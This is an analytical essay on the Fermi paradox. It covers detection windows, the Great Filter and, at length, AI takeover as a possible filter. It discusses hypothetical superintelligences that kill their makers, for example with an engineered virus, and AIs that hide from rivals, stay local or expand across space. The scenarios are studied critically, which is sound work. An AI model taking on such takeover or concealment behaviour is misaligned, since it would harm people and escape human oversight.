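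Solution 47 concerns quiet civilizations. Suppose that loud civilizations grow out of quiet ones, which last a million years on average. The higher the chance p that a quiet civilization turns loud, the fewer quiet ones there are for each loud one. We should expect at least one other quiet civilization to have ever existed in our Galaxy only if p is below about one in ten thousand, and one to be active now only if p is below about one in ten million. In Smart's picture the Galaxy contains billions of quiet civilizations, so p would have to be far smaller still. A singularity that reliably silenced civilizations would make p tiny, so this doesn't refute the solution, but it means the solution depends almost entirely on the singularity having that effect.

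Kipping notes that other researchers have forcefully challenged the assumption of unlikely steps. If they are right, the puzzle of why we appeared so early weakens. His model doesn't use that assumption, yet it still allows almost no exceptions.

### Signals from before the singularity

A civilization that eventually disappears might still be detectable beforehand. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects a singularity on Earth, objects that if civilizations were common, they would be at every stage of development, and we should have noticed some of them. Smart answers that the detectable stage is short. He thinks humanity may reach transcension in about 600 years. Webb calculates that even if we found a civilization as advanced as ours 100 light years away, there would be time for only three exchanges of messages before one side vanished.

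The singularity could help explain the silence even if every civilization broadcast for a while before disappearing. If 2.25 billion civilizations arose evenly over ten billion years, a new one appeared about every 4.4 years. If each broadcast for 600 years, signals from about 135 of them would be passing the Earth at any time. If those civilizations were scattered across a disc 100,000 light years wide, the nearest would typically be almost 4,000 light years away, too far for us to pick up stray broadcasts as weak as our own, though we might detect a deliberate beacon.

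Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, argues that the window may be shorter still. Garrett, a radio astronomer, supposes that technology improves exponentially at a rate α, and that we can detect it only between a lower level K<sub>min</sub>, where it is too weak, and an upper level K<sub>max</sub>, beyond which it works in ways we don't know how to look for. The detectable period is

τ = (1/α) ln(K<sub>max</sub>/K<sub>min</sub>)

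Garrett guesses that a technology improves a millionfold before it becomes obsolete, which makes the logarithm about 14. If technology doubles every 100 years, the window lasts about 2,000 years. Doubling every 25 years shortens it to about 500 years, and doubling every 5 years to about 100. For machine civilizations that improve themselves, he expects a window of less than 20 years. The result depends much more on the growth rate than on the millionfold guess, because a logarithm changes slowly.

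Garrett admits that civilizations will grow at different rates and that searches will tend to find the slow growers. If one civilization in a hundred has a 2,000-year detection window and the rest have 20-year windows, the slow ones make up about half of those we could detect at any moment. He also lists things that could outlast the window, such as automatic beacons, old infrastructure and the waste heat of large structures. The upper limit K<sub>max</sub> is the most doubtful part of the model, since a civilization that stops using radio must still give off waste heat.

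A very short window explains the lack of signals, but not the lack of self-replicating probes. A radio signal passes the Earth once, and we miss it if nobody is listening. Probes would still be spreading whether somebody launched them last century or two billion years ago, so we have to add up all the windows there have ever been. With Smart's numbers, that is 2.25 billion windows of 600 years each, or more than a trillion civilization-years in which nobody launched a probe. Windows of 20 years would still add up to 45 billion civilization-years.

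The available guesses leave a civilization centuries to launch such a probe, though a defender could argue that most of those years come before it can build one. Ivliev thinks humanity might be capable of self-extending, AI-run industry in space in 50 to 200 years. If Smart is right about transcension, that leaves at least four centuries to use it.

### Expansion that we wouldn't notice

Ivliev thinks AI makes the paradox stronger, because it removes the need for crews and much of the cost that made interstellar travel look unreasonable. He doubts that every civilization would go without backups elsewhere, but he expects AI-run expansion to be quiet. An AI in charge would see uncontrolled copying of probes as a serious risk, so it would limit how often they reproduce and keep their power use low.

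Such a programme could start small. There are about 10,000 star systems within 100 light years, so one launch a year for 10,000 years would send a probe to each. If each successful probe built two or three more from local material, Ivliev estimates that there would be between a million and a billion probes within a few million years. None of them would need to enclose a star or produce much waste heat.

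A defender of the singularity solution could instead argue that civilizations spread in a way we haven't noticed. Ivliev thinks it more likely that old, stable civilizations with this technology never arose within reach of us, because otherwise we should have found some trace, and because their absence requires no coordination among independent civilizations. But the expectation of a trace is hard to reconcile with his description of the probes, since we would have missed small, dormant machines on asteroids. He acknowledges that searches for artifacts remain underdeveloped, and recommends looking on the Moon, on asteroids and in stable orbits. Unnoticed spread would also require every civilization to stay inconspicuous, since even one that built on a large scale would be visible from a great distance.

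### Immunity from catastrophe

Some authors try to resolve the paradox by suggesting that gamma-ray bursts and similar disasters destroy civilizations before they can spread. In a 2006 paper described on Centauri Dreams, the Israeli theorist Itzhak Shechtman replied that a culture reaches a singularity very soon, in cosmic terms, after it reaches our level, and can then foresee most disasters and prevent or avoid them. Shechtman calls this "immunity-through-singularity".

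If he is right, natural disasters can do little to explain the absence of advanced civilizations, because they would have to strike in the short interval between the first radio transmitters and the singularity. If a fatal disaster occurs every hundred million years on average, the chance of one in a given 600 years is six in a million. Disasters could still keep life from reaching our level, which would make civilizations rare but would not explain why existing ones are silent.

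Shechtman believed that super-civilizations exist and that astronomers may be mistaking their work for poorly understood natural phenomena. His argument can support Webb's conclusion equally well. If a singularity made civilizations nearly indestructible, they would accumulate for billions of years, and each would have much longer to become the exception. They could still destroy themselves, however, possibly through the singularity itself.

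## AI takeover as the Great Filter

A singularity could also silence a civilization through an AI takeover, in which the AI systems it built permanently displace or destroy it. Some authors have proposed AI as the Great Filter because the Galaxy might be quiet if nearly every civilization ended this way, even if none chose to turn inward. A problem with this proposal is that the AI would still exist after the takeover.

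### What a filter has to do

*The Great Filter* lists nine steps from dead matter to a civilization that others can see: a suitable star system, molecules that reproduce, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, a civilization at our present stage, and an explosion of colonies. Specialists have plausible accounts of how life took each step so far. But space looks dead, so at least one step must be much less likely than it seems. If all the hard steps are behind us, our prospects may be good; otherwise, we will probably never colonize space on a large scale.

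Even a small share of the filter would be dangerous if it lay ahead. Hanson (2010), in *Beware Future Filters*, notes that none of the more than 10²⁰ stars we can see has produced a visible interstellar civilization, so the filter spans at least twenty powers of ten. If a tenth of it, or two powers of ten, is still to come, we have less than a 1 percent chance of spreading through space.

In *Where Are They?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008) asks what kind of catastrophe could be the Great Filter. The collapse of a society isn't enough. A civilization that lost a thousand years to each of a thousand collapses would be delayed by only a million years, and some planets are billions of years older than ours. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are poor candidates too, because some civilizations would be lucky enough to escape them. Bostrom thinks a more plausible candidate is a dangerous technology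 that virtually all sufficiently advanced civilizations eventually discover, and whose discovery almost always leads to existential disaster. His list of possible disasters includes a superintelligence with destructive goals.

AI plausibly meets the first condition if Vinge was right that competition makes superintelligence hard to avoid. The second is more doubtful because it requires almost everyone to fail to control what they build. Even an AI takeover that met both of Bostrom's conditions might not be the Great Filter, because those conditions cover only what happens to the civilization, and the machines that replaced it could still spread visibly from its planet. Hanson's original essay already counted small, self-reproducing machine intelligences among the likely colonists. An AI takeover can therefore be the Great Filter only if whatever survives it doesn't expand either.

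### Garrett's estimate

The fullest case for AI as the filter is Garrett (2024), *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, which compares the pace of AI with the pace of settling other planets. AI improves through data and computing power, with few physical obstacles. Settling another planet takes energy and new materials, and nobody has solved the medical or political problems of living there. Garrett thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few decades, while a self-sustaining settlement may take many decades or centuries. If the same is true elsewhere, nearly every civilization develops superintelligence while it still lives on one planet.

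Garrett describes two ways AI could destroy a civilization. Before AI is superintelligent, rival groups put it into weapons, and decisions made at machine speed turn a small conflict into a nuclear war that destroys people and machines alike. Later, a superintelligence might see its makers' demands for energy and space as a nuisance and release an engineered virus. Garrett doubts that merging with machines would save anyone, because an AI would gain little from a body that ages and needs a lot of maintenance.

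He argues that living on several planets would help because, if disaster struck one, the others could survive and learn from it. A civilization could also test advanced AI on an isolated outpost. This seems a better defence against a war or a virus than against a superintelligence, which could build its own rockets.

Garrett concludes that civilizations communicate by radio for only about 100 to 200 years. He puts this into the Drake equation as follows:

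N = (R × f<sub>p</sub> × n<sub>e</sub>) × (f<sub>l</sub> × f<sub>i</sub> × f<sub>c</sub>) × L ≈ 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01L

N is 1 if L is 100 years and 2 if L is 200 years. N includes us, so at most about one other civilization in the Galaxy would be using radio now. Large radio telescopes cover only a small patch of sky at a time, so they would probably miss it.

Only the first 0.1 in this calculation has much support from astronomy. The second, which covers the origin of life, intelligence and technology, is an assumption that Garrett calls highly optimistic, and he notes that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. The value of L comes from his forecast that superintelligence will arrive before settlement.

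The result depends heavily on these choices. If the three biological factors multiply to one in a million instead of one in ten, N is 10⁻⁷ × L, and only one civilization would be broadcasting at a time even if each broadcast for ten million years. With Garrett's optimistic value, the same lifetime would give 100,000. Garrett claims only that a short L is consistent with the failure of radio searches, and his calculation shows this, but a rare origin of life would explain that failure just as well.

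The optimistic figures also create a problem for Garrett. They imply one new civilization per century, or 100 million over ten billion years at a steady rate. If superintelligence killed most of them, our Galaxy has had tens of millions of superintelligences with no makers left to restrain them. Garrett acknowledges that machine civilizations would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread across the Galaxy. He takes their absence as further evidence that something stops civilizations within a few centuries. He may be right, but whatever stops civilizations must also stop the machines, and the machines would not be stopped by killing their makers.

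### The machines we don't see

This objection is older than Garrett's paper. Hanson's 2010 post credits it to Katja Grace, who had written her undergraduate thesis on the Great Filter. A powerful AI that visibly changed the universe can't be part of a filter that lies ahead of us because, as Hanson puts it, "we'd see the paperclips out there". The paperclips come from a thought experiment about an AI that turns everything it can reach into them. The same reasoning rules out fast-spreading nanotechnology and descendants who expand but no longer share our values. It does not rule out disasters that would be less visible from space, such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war, and a world government that permanently ends growth.

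*Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (Lewis, 2015) develops a point Lewis noticed in a parenthetical remark by Hanson. An AI that wipes out its makers and spreads is itself a form of expanding, lasting life, so the filter must also explain why we don't see such AIs. A commenter on another copy of the essay, *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, wrote that people around the Singularity Institute, an early AI-safety organization, had always thought that unfriendly AI "exacerbates, and certainly does not explain" the puzzle. Webb also writes that the singularity exacerbates the puzzle, for much the same reason.

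Stuart Armstrong argues in *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard* (2014) that a civilization with AI could easily colonize the universe, so the filter must strike before a civilization develops AI. He concludes that either AI is hard to build, or we are already close to building it and the filter must be behind us. Believing that AI is hard was reasonable in 2014, but it is much less so now that AI does part of the research on its own successors.

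One of Armstrong's readers tried to solve this problem by suggesting that species die just before they develop superintelligent AI. A weapon that uses weaker AI might kill them, much as in Garrett's war. But another commenter pointed out that different civilizations would presumably discover technologies in different orders. One might discover a deadly technology just before superintelligence, and another long after it.

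### Takeovers that leave nothing to see

AI takeover can be the Great Filter only if something also stops the AI from spreading. The simplest explanation is that the AI dies too. An AI that needs people to run its power stations and chip factories might kill them, through a mistake or a war, and then break down. This could happen only while AI could kill everyone but couldn't run an economy alone. Garrett himself finds it hard to imagine that a superintelligence would depend on its makers. The killing would also have to be very thorough, since survivors would have plenty of time to rebuild. Hanson wonders whether even extinction would be enough, because intelligence might evolve again in other primates or mammals.

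*Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* (Dougan, 2026) proposes that civilizations die out because they have too few children, not because machines take over. Their machines, which have only ever been tools, then stop running because nobody needs them any more.

The average number of children per woman worldwide fell from 5.3 in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023, and a population needs about 2.1 to replace itself. Dougan fits a curve to this trend and gets a long-run value of about 1.35. Each generation would then be 1.35/2.1, or 64 percent, as large as the one before. At that rate a population shrinks tenfold in a little over five generations, or about 150 years. In Dougan's model, 10 million people are left in 2549 and 10,000 in about 3000. If fertility fell to 0.6 instead, there would be 10,000 left by 2434.

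Projecting sixty years of data a thousand years ahead is risky, particularly because groups that kept having large families would make up more of each generation. But even if the forecast is right and holds for every species, it doesn't explain the absence of probes. Dougan's faster decline still leaves about four centuries in which somebody could launch one, and a self-replicating probe could keep working without its makers. Dougan infers from the empty sky that machines never become conscious, since otherwise we would see them colonizing the universe. But copying a probe doesn't obviously require consciousness, and we would see the same sky if nobody had ever built any machines.

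Alternatively, the AI might survive but have no goals beyond its own planetary system. A commenter on Armstrong's post argued that most takeovers would be accidents with early prototypes, whose designers would have given them purely local goals to make them safer or, in the case of weapons, more efficient. When someone objected that energy is useful for almost any goal, the commenter reasonably answered that energy from other stars would arrive far too late to help with a local one.

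An AI also has reasons other than energy to leave. An AI with a local goal could still face threats from elsewhere, including other civilizations' machines, and a few distant outposts could guard against them with few resources. Even an AI that cared only about maximizing its own reward signal would presumably want to protect that signal. Another of Armstrong's readers imagined an AI that destroys all life on its planet to end suffering. Such an AI would expect life to appear on other planets too, and might try to destroy it there.

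This explanation requires an AI ambitious enough to take a planet from its makers and hold it forever, but not ambitious enough to send anything beyond it. Some AIs might be like that. But with 100 million independent takeovers, the Galaxy would have at least an even chance of being empty only if each takeover had less than about a 1 in 140 million chance of leading to expansion. If takeovers are accidents with prototypes, their outcomes seem unlikely to be so uniform.

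The AI might also be hiding. *The Dark Planet*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a superintelligence might fear attack by older and more powerful rivals, so it would camouflage itself and dismantle its makers' radio beacons. This fear would give every AI the same reason to be quiet, whatever its goals. But it makes sense only if a rival can attack across interstellar distances, and an AI worried about future rivals would have a motive to reach their planets first. Hiding could explain why we haven't detected such an AI, but it explains less well why none has interfered with us.

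### Expansion too fast to see

The remaining reply is that the AI does expand, but we wouldn't see it coming. Aaronson, writing about Hanson's model of loud civilizations, describes such an expansion as a sphere growing at nearly the speed of light, so it arrives soon after its light does.

How much warning observers get before the civilization's sphere reaches them depends on how fast it expands. If its edge moves at a fraction v of the speed of light, it takes d/v years to cover d light years, while light takes d years, so observers at that distance have d(1/v − 1) years of warning. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, the sphere has yet to take a fraction 1 − v³ of the space that the civilization's first light has reached.

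| Speed, as a fraction of light speed | Warning at 100,000 light years | Share of space that can see the sphere but is still outside it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 900,000 years | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 100,000 years | 87.5% |
| 0.9 | 11,000 years | 27% |
| 0.99 | 1,000 years | 3% |
| 0.999 | 100 years | 0.3% |

If the civilization expanded at a tenth of the speed of light, nearly everyone able to notice it would have a long time to do so. The reply therefore works only at very high speeds. Lewis's commenters discussed at length how to stop a probe travelling that fast, but they did not solve the problem.

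Fast expansion also does little to explain why we see no AIs in our own Galaxy. As one of Aaronson's readers objected, the ten million years he allows a civilization to perfect its technology is long compared with the time needed to cross the Milky Way. If takeovers were common here, an expanding AI should have reached us long ago. Our existence on an uncolonized planet suggests that no takeover happened nearby, or at least none that led to expansion. Fast expansion can therefore explain why we don't see distant AIs, but it makes AI a poor candidate for the filter, since the model requires some earlier obstacle to keep expanding civilizations rare. The model also works equally well whether the AIs' makers are leading the expansion or dead.

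### The same silence, opposite fates

Whether the makers survive and whether anything expands visibly are separate questions, and together they give four outcomes.

| | Nothing expands visibly | Something expands visibly |
|---|---|---|
| **The makers survive** | They turn inward, or choose to stay small | They colonize space, probably with help from AI |
| **The makers don't survive** | The AI dies, shuts down, stays local or hides | The AI colonizes space |

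An empty sky is evidence against visible expansion, at least close enough for us to have noticed. But we can't infer from it whether the makers of a quiet civilization are alive. We would see nothing whether they had turned inward and were perhaps flourishing in some dense, efficient form, or had been killed or disempowered by an AI that stayed at home. Smart's prediction about living planets doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because a planet would also lose its signs of life if its AI killed everything on it.

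Solution 47 does not specify what happens to the makers of the superintelligence. In some of Vinge's routes to superintelligence, people improve themselves, and it is debatable whether they survive or their successors replace them.

### Silence as evidence about AI risk

Lewis argues that, because we see no sign of alien civilizations, the more confident we are that the Great Filter lies ahead, the less we should expect an expanding AI to destroy us. If we are instead confident that such an AI is our main danger, we should think that most of the filter is behind us.

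That still leaves open how dangerous AI is. Let r be the chance that a civilization at our level ends in a takeover. Let a be the chance that a takeover leads to visible expansion, and b the chance that a civilization which keeps control of its AI expands visibly. The overall chance of visible expansion is

q = ra + (1 − r)b

If n such civilizations arose early enough for us to see the results, and they behaved independently, the chance that we would see nothing is (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>. When a and b are equal, q equals both and r drops out. So if takeovers and safe development are equally likely to have visible results, seeing nothing is not evidence for one over the other.

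Suppose instead that takeovers expand more often, with a at 0.9 and b at 0.5. A civilization then has a 14 percent chance of staying quiet if r is 0.9, and a 46 percent chance if r is 0.1. With ten civilizations, complete silence is about 150,000 times as likely at the lower risk. Silence is therefore strong evidence that the risk is low, but only if the ten civilizations existed. If we initially consider it equally likely that there were none, silence almost certainly means there were none, and the probability of silence differs by less than a tenth of a percent between the two values of r. Lewis similarly concedes that intelligent life might be extremely rare and still have only a one in ten chance of getting through an intelligence explosion.

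Silence is therefore informative about AI risk only if a and b differ and we have reason to think that many civilizations reached our level. It would then be a bad sign if safe civilizations usually expanded and AIs that had taken over usually did not, and a good sign if the reverse were true.

Some ways of reasoning about our place in the universe, such as the self-indication assumption, favour universes where life often reaches our stage. According to Hanson, Grace's thesis found that this assumption and the two other main approaches all make a large future filter more likely than it would otherwise seem. If this is right, there is more reason to worry about disasters that leave nothing behind to expand, including the quiet kinds of AI takeover.

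Garrett recommends strict regulation of AI and settlements on other planets. If AI has stopped nearly every civilization, these remedies would also be harder to believe in, because many of those civilizations presumably thought of both. Bostrom sees no reason to expect that we would be luckier than most other species at our stage.

New observations could change the estimate of n more directly. Bostrom hopes that Mars is sterile, because if life began independently on two planets around one star, the origin of life is probably not the hard step. Fossils of complex animals there would be worse news, since they would rule out several more candidates for a filter in our past. A radio signal from a nearby civilization at our level would rule out nearly all of them. We would then have good reason to think that something usually stops civilizations like ours from expanding, but we would still need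 evidence that AI takeovers tend to be quiet to blame AI.
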